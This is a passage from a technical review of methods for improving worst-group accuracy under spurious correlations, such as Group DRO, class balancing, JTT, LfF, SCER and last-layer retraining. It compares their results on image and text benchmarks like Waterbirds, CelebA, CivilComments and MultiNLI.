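| Class balancing | rare labels | no | optional |
| Just Train Twice | examples that a first model gets wrong | no | usually |
| Learning from Failure | examples that a deliberately biased model finds hard | no | usually |

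### Group DRO

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on the training examples of group g. Sagawa and colleagues solve this by giving each group a weight q_g and alternating two updates. After drawing an example from group g, the algorithm multiplies q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the group weights so that they add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the network, scaled by q_g.

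Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 25%, η is 0.01, and the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups. After 100 updates per group, waterbirds on land have a weight of 69%. If the network improves on them, their weight stops growing and another group can overtake them.

Like fixed extra weights, Group DRO has little effect once a network has memorised the training set. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO with the usual settings scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as standard training, and 66.4% on MultiNLI, against 65.7% for standard training. They then tried two ways of keeping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Stopping training early worked for both images and text, raising Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. A much stronger penalty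 on large weights worked almost as well for the image networks, but it left BERT's worst-group accuracy unchanged or lower. Group DRO therefore carried over to text when combined with early stopping, but not when combined with the stronger penalty.

A further refinement adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This makes training focus more on small groups, whose accuracy drops more between training and test. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest, and the refinement raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Sagawa and colleagues did not try it with the weight penalty on MultiNLI because the penalty had not helped there.

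### Gains on images and text

Izmailov and colleagues compared Group DRO with standard training on all four benchmarks, using early stopping. On the image datasets, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points on Waterbirds (from 68.9% to 90.7%) and 47 points on CelebA (from 44.0% to 90.6%). On the text datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points on CivilComments (from 61.0% to 80.4%) and 6 points on MultiNLI (from 67.5% to 73.5%). The method's true advantage is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers tuned Group DRO, but not standard training, for worst-group accuracy. They also give no error bars for Group DRO on text.

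Other reported gains on MultiNLI are larger. Sagawa and colleagues reported an increase from 66.4% to 77.7% after a wider search over settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints results that Yang and colleagues obtained with group labels. In those results, Group DRO helped about as much on text as on images, gaining 9.2 points on MultiNLI (66.8% to 76.0%) and 9.5 on Waterbirds (69.1% to 78.6%).

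MultiNLI also leaves less room for improvement. BERT averaged only 82.8% on it with standard training in the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues, so removing the shortcut could hardly lift the worst group above the low 80s. A fairer measure is how far Group DRO closes the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Given group labels, it removes most of that gap in both text and images. The gap shrank from 16.4 points to 3.7 on MultiNLI, from 33.3 to 2.1 on Waterbirds and from 47.1 to 4.0 on CelebA.

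Group reweighting is simpler than Group DRO but less dependable. It fixes the weights in advance, usually by sampling every group equally often. In the same search it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below Group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, which was below standard training. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that reweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Izmailov and colleagues also saw a drop on MultiNLI, from 67.5% to 62.0%.

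The size of the weights cannot be the whole reason. Equal sampling makes the network see each entailment with a negation word 44 times as often as a pair from the largest MultiNLI group, but the factor on Waterbirds is even larger, at 62. The drop in accuracy also doesn't always occur, since Yang and colleagues got 72.3% on MultiNLI by resampling the groups. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights can match Group DRO when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and even where good weights exist, they may not be the ones calculated from group sizes.

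### How much comes from balancing the labels

Class balancing needs only the labels that every training set already has. LaBonte and colleagues distinguish three forms. CelebA, with 138,503 people who are not blond and 24,267 who are, shows the difference:

- *Subsetting* discards non-blond people at random until 24,267 remain, then trains on this fixed subset.
- *Upsampling* keeps all the pictures but draws blond and non-blond people equally often, so each blond person appears 5.7 times as often as each of the others.
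- *Upweighting* draws pictures as usual and multiplies the loss on blond people by 5.7.

On average, an example has the same influence under upsampling as under upweighting. None of the three class-balancing methods has any effect on MultiNLI, because its labels are already equally common.

Class balancing should therefore account for much of Group DRO's gain when one label is rare, and for little of it when the labels are balanced. This table checks that against the results of Izmailov and colleagues, who used upsampling. It compares the share of Group DRO's gain that class balancing achieved with the share predicted from the log-odds in the previous section. The predicted share is the fraction of the push towards the wrong label that came from label frequencies rather than the cue.

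| Dataset | Larger to smaller label | Standard | Class balancing | Group DRO | Share of the gain | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 7.8 : 1 | 61.0% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 92% | 84% |
| CelebA | 5.7 : 1 | 44.0% | 76.8% | 90.6% | 70% | 45% |
| Waterbirds | 3.3 : 1 | 68.9% | 74.5% | 90.7% | 26% | 29% |
| MultiNLI | 1 : 1 | 67.5% | 68.0% | 73.5% | 8% | 0% |

The datasets fall in the same order in both columns, with the two text datasets at opposite ends. On CivilComments, nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments, so the improvement is weak evidence that Group DRO fixed the model's reliance on identity terms. On MultiNLI, Group DRO had to act on the spurious cue itself. Label frequencies predict this pattern much better than whether a dataset contains images or text, though four datasets are too few to establish a rule and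 the CelebA figure for class balancing varied by almost eight points between runs.

### When class balancing fails

The class-balancing scores in the table depend on early stopping. Izmailov and colleagues used group labels in the validation set (data held out for choosing settings) to decide when to stop training. When they trained to the end, class balancing scored only 46.1% on CelebA and 63.4% on CivilComments, within about two points of standard training.

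LaBonte and colleagues studied this collapse by fine-tuning a ConvNeXt-V2 on the image datasets and BERT on CivilComments, without early stopping, until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA this took about three times as many steps as usual. Upsampling and upweighting at first improved worst-group accuracy on both CelebA and CivilComments, but the improvement disappeared as training went on. The researchers think the models overfit the minority group within the rarer label, such as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, because these examples recur so often. If so, repetition causes the collapse in both images and text.

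Subsetting avoids the repetition, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The group counts explain why. Subsetting removes examples only from the more common label, and so does damage if that label contains a small minority group:

| Dataset | Minority group within the common label | Before subsetting | After | Minority group within the rare label (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 | waterbirds on land: 56 |
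| CelebA | non-blond men | 66,874 | about 11,700 | blond men: 1,387 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic with a mention | 90,337 | about 11,600 | toxic without a mention: 12,731 |

Subsetting cuts the share of landbirds among Waterbirds pictures with a water background from 15% to 5%, so water becomes a more reliable sign of a waterbird. On CelebA, by contrast, it raises the share of men who are blond from 2% to 11%, which weakens the link between being a man and not being blond. Waterbirds is also by far the smallest dataset, and some of the harm may come from training on 2,226 pictures instead of 4,795.

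In these experiments, the collapse occurred on both CelebA, an image dataset, and a text dataset, while subsetting did harm on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, although both are image datasets. The architecture mattered little, since LaBonte and colleagues saw both failures with ResNets and Swin transformers.

Their remedy, *mixture balancing*, combines the methods by discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one to close the remaining gap. With a ratio of 3:1 on CivilComments, training keeps about 91,500 non-toxic comments and draws each toxic comment three times as often as a non-toxic one, instead of nearly eight times. This ratio gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the class-balancing methods on CivilComments (77.6%), as did a ratio of 2:1 on Waterbirds (81.1%). On CelebA, subsetting alone remained best, at 74.1%.

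### Guessing the groups from a model's errors

Class balancing cannot help when the labels are already balanced, and balancing groups instead requires group labels, which are expensive to collect. Two methods are designed to find the minority examples automatically, on the assumption that a model that relies on the shortcut will get them wrong.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced the simpler of the two, often called JTT. JTT trains a first model in the standard way, with some regularisation so that it doesn't memorise the exceptions, and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies. It then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. In the two-cue example, if the first model followed the background, it would misclassify exactly the 500 minority pictures out of 10,000. Giving them 19 times the normal weight would make them count as much as the other 9,500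 combined, and the background would stop predicting the label.

The multiplier strongly affects what the second model learns. Yang and colleagues searched values from 1 to about 316. At 316, the 500 pictures would outweigh the rest by 17 to 1, and the second model would learn the reverse shortcut, that a water background means a landbird.

*Learning from Failure* (2020), or LfF, trains two networks at the same time. The first is biased on purpose, by means of a loss that shrinks the gradient of each example by a factor p^q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With q at 0.7, an example at p = 0.95 keeps 96% of its normal pull on the network, while one at p = 0.05 keeps only 12%. Whatever rule the network picks up early therefore gets stronger, and the exceptions hardly disturb it. The second network learns from all the examples with the weight

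W = (loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network),

where both losses are the usual cross-entropy. If the second network is still undecided between two labels, an example to which the biased network gives 0.95 gets a weight of 0.07, and one to which it gives 0.05 gets 0.81. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, files this under "be different" supervision, which trains a model to differ from one known to be biased.

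Yang and colleagues tested both methods, among many others, without group labels in either the training or the validation set. They chose settings by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any label. MIMIC-CXR is the chest X-ray dataset from the previous section, and the task in MIMICNotes is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient dies. Some of the worst-group accuracies are below.

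| Method | Waterbirds (image) | CelebA (image) | MIMIC-CXR (image) | CivilComments (text) | MultiNLI (text) | MIMICNotes (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 68.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 80.4% |
| Group DRO, with labels as groups | 73.1% | 68.3% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 83.7% |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 67.5% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 82.6% |
| Class reweighting | 71.9% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 59.3% | 64.2% | 84.0% |
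| Class reweighting, square root | 71.0% | 66.9% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 63.8% | 83.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 64.9% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 62.2% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 84.0% |

LfF gained six points on Waterbirds but lost 21 on CivilComments and nine on MultiNLI. JTT gained two points on Waterbirds and lost 12 on CivilComments. Its 1.3-point loss on MultiNLI means little, because class reweighting lost 2.2 points there even though it should have no effect.

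Whether the two methods helped did not depend consistently on whether the data were images or text. The results on Waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI alone suggest that the methods work on images and fail on text, but both lost points on two image datasets, CelebA and MIMIC-CXR, and gained more than three on MIMICNotes, which is text. MIMICNotes has only class imbalance, and every method in the table helped there. Results were also similar on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, which Yang and colleagues class as having only attribute imbalance. None of the 16 alternatives to standard training in the full comparison improved on it by more than half a point on either dataset.

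Partial class balancing also worked better than full balancing on CivilComments. Weights based on the square root of the label frequencies gained five points, while full reweighting lost four. This agrees with the success of the 3:1 mixture, although that result comes from the version of the dataset with a single yes-or-no identity attribute.

Results on MultiNLI may be poor partly because a model's errors there are a weak indicator of its shortcuts. The training accuracies reported by Sagawa and colleagues allow a rough check. On Waterbirds, a standard model stopped early misclassified 13.8% of all training pictures but 92.9% of the worst group, so this group was 6.7 times as common among the errors as in the data. The factor was 9.9 on CelebA and only 2.5 on MultiNLI. If the worst MultiNLI group was the smallest one, entailments with a negation word, it made up less than 2% of the errors.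 Nearly all the extra weight given to errors would then go to sentence pairs that were difficult for other reasons.

LaBonte and colleagues also question the assumption behind JTT that a first model does badly on minority groups early in training and better later. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy can instead fall as training continues if the classes are balanced by upsampling. They therefore argue that JTT may be justified only with a suitable form of class balancing.

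### What group labels in the validation set add

The test by Yang and colleagues was harsher than the setting for which JTT was designed. "Just Train Twice" considers the case in which group labels are missing from the training data but may be available for a much smaller validation set. Park and colleagues reprint the scores that Yang and colleagues obtained when they used such labels to choose the settings:

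| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 69.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.2% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 63.6% |

JTT no longer does worse than standard training on CivilComments, and now at least matches it on all four datasets. JTT's CelebA score rises by 22 points, though with a standard deviation of 10. LfF improves on both text datasets but still does worse than standard training on them and on CelebA. Poor selection thus explains JTT's failure on text much better than it explains LfF's.

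It is hard to select a good model without group labels. In the two-cue example, the background predicts each label correctly more often than the bird does, so a model that follows the background would have higher worst-class accuracy than one that follows the bird. Detecting the first model's failure on the minority groups would require group labels.

The Waterbirds scores hardly depend on these labels, probably because of how the benchmark's validation set is built. It contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. A model that used only the background would get about half of each class wrong, so worst-class accuracy reveals the shortcut without group labels. The validation sets of the other three benchmarks keep roughly the same mix as the training data, so worst-class accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut in the same way. Some of the apparent advantage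 of images over text in the table without group labels therefore comes from the Waterbirds validation set.

Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about doing without the labels. Over six datasets, choosing by worst-class accuracy fell short of the best possible choice by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 15.0 for choosing by overall accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy picked the same form of class balancing as worst-group accuracy on all three of their datasets. These are good reasons to prefer worst-class accuracy to overall accuracy, but some methods lost much more than the average, such as JTT, which lost 13 points on CivilComments.

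### Newer methods tested on both

Park and colleagues' own method, SCER (November 2025), adds a term to a worst-group loss like that of Group DRO, and needs group labels in training. It acts on the embeddings, the vectors that the network computes just before its last layer. For each group it averages the embeddings of the group's examples. The difference between two groups with the same label but different backgrounds gives a "spurious direction", and the difference between two groups with the same background but different labels gives a "core direction". The training loss is

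L = L_worst + λ₁S − λ₂C,

where S measures how strongly the last layer's weights follow the spurious direction, C does the same for the core direction, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term.

The method is motivated by a theorem about an idealised case with two labels and two backgrounds, in which the training data contain no minority examples and each group's embeddings follow a bell curve of the same shape. The error rate on the worst group is then usually Φ(S/2 − C/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives an error of 50% when S and C are equal, and 16% when C is 2 and S is 0. Unlike the theorem, the method takes absolute values of the differences between groups, which discards their signs.

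Nothing in this construction is specific to images, and SCER did well in both modalities. In a comparison that follows the set-up of Izmailov and colleagues, it beat their early-stopped Group DRO on every benchmark:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.7% | 90.6% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| SCER | 91.7% | 91.9% | 82.9% | 77.9% |

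The 4.4-point gain on MultiNLI that Park and colleagues highlight for SCER is measured against the low Group DRO score discussed above. SCER's 77.9% is almost identical to the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with Group DRO in 2019. In Park and colleagues' main comparison, which uses the set-up of Yang and colleagues, SCER leads Group DRO on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. On CivilComments in that comparison, SCER's 74.0% is within the margin of error of the 73.7% for LISA, an older method that blends pairs of training examples from different groups.

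SCER's clearest advantage was on coloured digits, where colour is the spurious feature. When colour matched the label in 99% of the training examples, SCER reached 56.0% on the worst group and Group DRO reached 38.7%. When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and Group DRO 44.1%. Park and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on text.

Two other recent methods did well on one image dataset and poorly on a text dataset, but the switch to text may not be the reason. PDE (2023) starts training on balanced data and gradually adds the rest, and ElRep (2025) penalises large values in the final-layer representation. They reached 90.3% and 88.8% on Waterbirds, but only 65.8% and 66.8% on MultiNLI, no better than standard training. The Waterbirds scores come from the methods' own papers, whereas Park and colleagues ran the MultiNLI tests. In those tests, the average accuracy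 of both methods was also about 12 points below that of standard training, which suggests that the settings did not suit the task. Park and colleagues also ran both methods on MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog photographs, where they scored 4.5 and 10.5 points below standard training.

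## Does retraining only the last layer work on text as it does on images?

Group DRO and the other rebalancing methods train the whole network, whereas Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, retrains only the last layer. DFR assumes that a network that relies on the background after standard training has often learned to recognise the bird too, but its last layer gives the bird's features too little weight.

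### How the method works

A classifier such as a ResNet-50 or BERT has two parts. A long series of layers, the *feature extractor*, turns the input into a vector of numbers (its features), and a final linear layer combines these numbers into a score for each label. Izmailov and colleagues carry out DFR in these steps:

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the standard way.
2. Take held-out data with group labels, and draw the same number of examples from every group.
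3. Run these examples through the feature extractor, without changing it, and record their vectors.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the vectors by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random group-balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

In the two-cue example, suppose the extractor outputs one feature for the background and one for the bird, each +1 if it indicates a waterbird and −1 if it indicates a landbird. Standard training gives them weights of 2.94 and 2.20. A waterbird on land whose bird feature is correct scores −2.94 + 2.20 = −0.74, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In group-balanced data the background doesn't predict the label, so retraining the last layer on that data gives the background a weight of 0. The same picture then scores +2.20, a 90% probability of "waterbird",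 although neither feature has changed.

DFR retrains only the last layer, so it cannot improve the features the extractor produces. If those features identified the bird correctly only 60% of the time, the retrained network would be right 60% of the time in every group. Worst-group accuracy after DFR therefore also measures how well the extractor represents the core feature, and Izmailov and colleagues use it mainly for that purpose.

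DFR needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO, which requires them for the whole training set. The smallest group in the validation set limits the size of a balanced subset to 532 pictures on Waterbirds, 728 on CelebA, 3,678 sentence pairs on MultiNLI and 8,444 comments on CivilComments. But the held-out examples also give DFR extra training data. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set, which gives DFR an advantage over methods that use the validation set only to choose settings.

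### The gains on images and text

These are the worst-group accuracies that Izmailov and colleagues report, with a ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text:

| Dataset | Standard training | Standard training, then DFR | Gain in points | Group DRO with early stopping | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 22.2 | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 45.4 | 90.6% | 91.1% |
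| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 17.8 | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 5.1 | 73.5% | 73.3% |

DFR helped on all four datasets, though much less on MultiNLI, where Group DRO also gained little. On the text datasets, DFR achieved 85% of Group DRO's gain on MultiNLI and 92% on CivilComments, compared with 97% on CelebA and slightly over 100% on Waterbirds, the image datasets. By this measure, DFR carried over to text fairly well.

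DFR's 18-point gain on CivilComments is weaker evidence about identity terms than its size suggests, because group-balanced data also correct for the rarity of toxic comments. Class balancing alone reached 78.9%, almost the same as DFR. On MultiNLI, class balancing has no effect, so DFR's five-point gain there probably comes from a change in how the network uses negation.

To test the claim behind the method, Izmailov and colleagues also trained networks with Group DRO, class balancing or group reweighting, then applied DFR to them. If those methods taught a network more about the core feature, it should still outperform a standard network after both received a new last layer. But after DFR, no method beat standard training by more than about two points on images or text. DFR also failed to improve the best Group DRO networks on these benchmarks, which suggests that their last layers were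 already close to optimal. The researchers conclude that the other methods work mostly by weighting the features better.

Retraining the last layer also partly explains why group reweighting lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.5% to 62.0%. With a new last layer, the same network reached 71.6%, a point below the standard network after DFR, so reweighting had mostly damaged the last layer and left the features nearly intact. Class balancing seems to fail in long training runs for a similar reason. Without early stopping, it scored 46.1% on CelebA and 63.4% on CivilComments, and DFR raised these scores to 88.3% and 78.5%.

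An experiment with weight decay, the penalty on large weights, shows that a text model can have a badly weighted last layer as severe as those in image models. These are the results for BERT-Base on MultiNLI:

| Weight decay | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 81.4% | 63.2% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 74.5% | 43.0% | 66.0% |
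| 10 | 63.5% | 23.4% | 39.9% |

At a weight decay of 3, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 23 points, as much as on Waterbirds. At 10 the features themselves had deteriorated, and DFR could recover only part of the loss. (The first row differs from the 72.6% above because these models trained for five passes through the data instead of ten, with slightly different settings.)

The evidence that Group DRO does not improve the features is weaker for MultiNLI than for the image datasets. The Group DRO model in this comparison reached only 73.5%, while Sagawa and colleagues, who also trained BERT with Group DRO, reached 77.7%. A model that good might have better features, but the comparison did not include one.

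### What pre-training supplies

DFR works only if the extractor has learned the core feature, either in pre-training or from the task's own data. Izmailov and colleagues separated these two sources by applying DFR to extractors that had never been trained on the task. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet reached 88.2% this way. Training the extractor on Waterbirds first raised the figure only to 92.9%, so pre-training had already supplied most of what the task requires.

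On MultiNLI it was not. The researchers also trained a last layer to predict whether the second sentence contained one of the four negation words, to measure how easily the spurious feature can be read from the same vectors. This table gives worst-group accuracy for both predictions. Guessing would score about 33% for the label and 50% for the negation word.

| Model | Negation word, before fine-tuning | Negation word, after | Label, before fine-tuning | Label, after |
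|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 69.9% | 83.6% | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 57.6% | 81.0% | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 77.0% | 80.0% | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 66.4% | 68.3% | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT-Large did slightly worse than BERT-Base at predicting the label. The DeBERTa models started well ahead of both but still gained more than 20 points from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the negation word easier to read from the features of every model, although only slightly for the DeBERTa models. But on CelebA, gender became harder to read from the features of many models during training, and on Waterbirds the background showed no consistent trend.

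Pre-training is still necessary for MultiNLI. A BERT-Base that started from random weights reached only 45.4% after fine-tuning and DFR, while its features predicted the negation word with 94.9% accuracy. With fine-tuning alone, the model thus learned the spurious feature very well but the core feature poorly.

Training the extractor on the task also helps with some image datasets, so the contrast between Waterbirds and MultiNLI is not a general difference between images and text. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same test on satellite photographs, where the task is to identify the type of building or land use, and on chest X-rays, where it is to detect a collapsed lung. Neither looks much like the photographs in ImageNet, and in both cases every model improved when its extractor was trained on the task. CelebA falls in between. The best extractor that had never seen the dataset reached 88.3%,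 against 92.2% for the best one trained on it. The benefit probably depends on how close the task is to what the model learned in pre-training, and Waterbirds is unusually close. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

The X-rays also show that DFR can have trouble with images. The spurious feature is a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the data contain no healthy patients with a drain. Because one of the four groups is missing, Izmailov and colleagues couldn't balance the groups and instead fit the last layer to all the held-out images. The area under the ROC curve for the worst group rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

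### Why other studies found no gain on inference

Two later studies report that DFR did worse than standard training on MultiNLI. They did not run the same procedure, however:

| Study | Data used to retrain the last layer | What was balanced | Result on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | held-out | label and negation word | worst group: 67.5% to 72.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, with group labels | held-out | label and negation word | worst group: 66.8% to 68.5% |
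| Yang and colleagues, without group labels | held-out | label only | worst group: 66.4% to 63.8% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | taken from the training set | label and each of several automatically discovered cues | BERT's average accuracy fell by 3.4 points |

The 2.6-point drop that Yang and colleagues found without group labels is the easiest result to explain. Without those labels, methods designed to balance groups balance the classes instead. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so negation still predicts contradiction as strongly as before in the data used to retrain the last layer. Nothing in that data would lead the layer to give negation less weight. The drop may also be mostly noise, since it is only slightly larger than the 2.3-point standard deviation of the score for standard training.

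The same substitution did much less harm on Waterbirds, as the worst-group accuracies from this study show:

| Dataset | Standard training, no group labels | DFR, labels balanced | Standard training, group labels available | DFR, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 62.6% | 90.4% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
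| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.5% |

(Standard training differs between the two settings because Yang and colleagues chose the models differently. With group labels they used accuracy on the test set itself, to estimate the best each method could do.)

The even mix of backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set explains this, since balancing the labels also makes every group a quarter of the data. On CelebA, balancing the labels raises the share of blond men in the validation data only from 0.9% to 3.0%, and on MultiNLI the smallest group stays at 0.7%. Much of the contrast between images and text when group labels are unavailable therefore comes from the makeup of the validation sets.

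Retraining only the last layer helped less on text than on images in this study. Even with group labels, deep feature reweighting (DFR) gained only six points on CivilComments and less than two on MultiNLI, both text datasets, compared with 22 on Waterbirds and 28 on CelebA, both image datasets.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried DFR with groups that needed no human labels. They used the code that UNMASK writes for each cue to sort the training set, rather than held-out data, into examples with and without that cue. For every cue the model had been shown to use, they formed a group for each combination of label and whether the cue is present, cut the groups to equal size, and pooled the resulting examples across cues.

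On CivilComments, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava count 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities, so these scores are not comparable with the 78.8% that Izmailov and colleagues measured on four groups. Ravuru and Srivastava say their result matches the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues published for hand-labelled groups. That is encouraging, but the 70.1% comes from separate training runs, and a direct comparison would have used the same models.

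Part of the improvement probably has nothing to do with identity. As a check, the researchers also defined the groups by the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, all of which were insults and none of which referred to any of the eight identities. DFR with these groups still averaged 64.8%, achieving nearly half of the full gain, although the result varied by about seven points between runs. Balanced labels are a likely reason, because groups of equal size contain as many toxic comments as non-toxic ones however they are defined. Balanced labels are also a likely reason for the DFR result of Izmailov and colleagues.

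On MultiNLI, retraining BERT's last layer lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points and sharply lowered worst-group accuracy. A gain in the minority groups can justify a loss in average accuracy, as in the two-cue example, but BERT had no such gain. RoBERTa's results stayed close to those from standard training.

Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation is that a last layer cannot reweight syntactic patterns spread over three labels when the rest of the network is frozen. The number of labels cannot be the whole problem, because Izmailov and colleagues gained five points by retraining the last layer of the same type of BERT on the same three labels. However, they balanced their data only for negation. Most of the cues that UNMASK found also involve negation or similar words, but three involve word overlap. Joshi and colleagues found that a model loses accuracy when information about overlap is removed.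 Retraining on data in which overlap does not predict the label may therefore make the last layer discard features it needs. Neither study tested this inference.

Reusing training data could also have contributed. A network that fits its training set well already classifies most of the minority examples in it correctly, so those examples provide little evidence that the last layer is weighted badly. But Ravuru and Srivastava also reused training data on CivilComments, where BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training comments, and DFR still worked.

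Their other results support the part of the explanation about freezing. When they used the same kind of groups to fine-tune all of BERT instead of only the last layer, it kept most of its accuracy on MultiNLI and did competitively on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts. On CivilComments, BERT did better when only the last layer was retrained (71.8%) than when the whole network was (67.0%). One would expect this difference if standard training leaves more of the core feature unlearned in natural language inference than in toxicity detection.

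### When better features are needed

Yang and colleagues studied this question directly, by varying how they trained the extractor and the last layer separately. For each part they compared standard training with two forms of balancing, one that samples groups equally and one that reweights them. They then averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over the datasets that share a dominant type of shift:

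| Type of shift | Balancing the extractor's training | Balancing the last layer's training |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

They conclude that the features from standard training are good enough when the problem is a spurious correlation or a rare label, but not when an attribute is rare, as in MultiNLI.

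The zero for attribute imbalance is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang and colleagues report results without group labels unless they state otherwise, and without group labels the experiment balances only the classes. The classes are already balanced in MultiNLI and nearly balanced in MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray dataset that also has only attribute imbalance. Retraining the last layer on balanced classes could therefore hardly have changed the results on either dataset, however good the features were.

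The results with group labels are better evidence. Two of the four methods in this table, DFR and classifier retraining, retrain only the last layer. They are similar, but classifier retraining samples the groups equally, whereas DFR fits a logistic regression to a balanced subset. The other two methods train the whole network.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Classifier retraining | Group resampling, whole network | Group DRO, whole network |
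|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (image) | 69.1% | 91.0% | 79.7% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| CelebA (image) | 62.6% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR (image) | 68.9% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| CivilComments (text) | 63.7% | 69.6% | 71.1% | 73.3% | 70.6% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 66.8% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% | 76.0% |

Of the four fixes, DFR ranked first on Waterbirds and CelebA and last on the other three datasets. On MultiNLI, Group DRO gained nine points and DFR gained less than two. If Group DRO worked only by improving the last layer, DFR should have come much closer, so for natural language inference this result counts against Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion. The methods ranked in the same order on the X-rays as on MultiNLI, which suggests that DFR's weakness is not specific to text.

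These results call for some caution, because Izmailov and colleagues got DFR scores on MultiNLI four to five points higher than those here. A better-tuned last layer would narrow the gap to Group DRO but not close it. DFR's large lead on Waterbirds is also partly due to the extra waterbirds on land in the validation set.

On MultiNLI, DFR helped the stronger pre-trained model less, adding 1.9 points to DeBERTa-Base and 7.7 to BERT-Base. On Waterbirds, DFR still raised a strong ConvNeXt from 88.9% to 97.2%.

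### Fewer group labels, and why retraining helps at all

Even a small held-out set with group labels can be expensive, particularly when the spurious feature is a trait such as a person's gender or religion. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy without group labels, provided that the classes in the held-out data were balanced. They also found a gain when the held-out data was drawn at random from the training set and had the same imbalance between groups, which they called a "free lunch".

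The finding was hard to explain, because a new last layer should learn to rely on the spurious correlation again if the held-out data contain the same correlation as the training data. Several of the same researchers looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). They started from a hypothesis based on *neural collapse*, in which the feature vectors of training examples with the same label move towards their average late in training.

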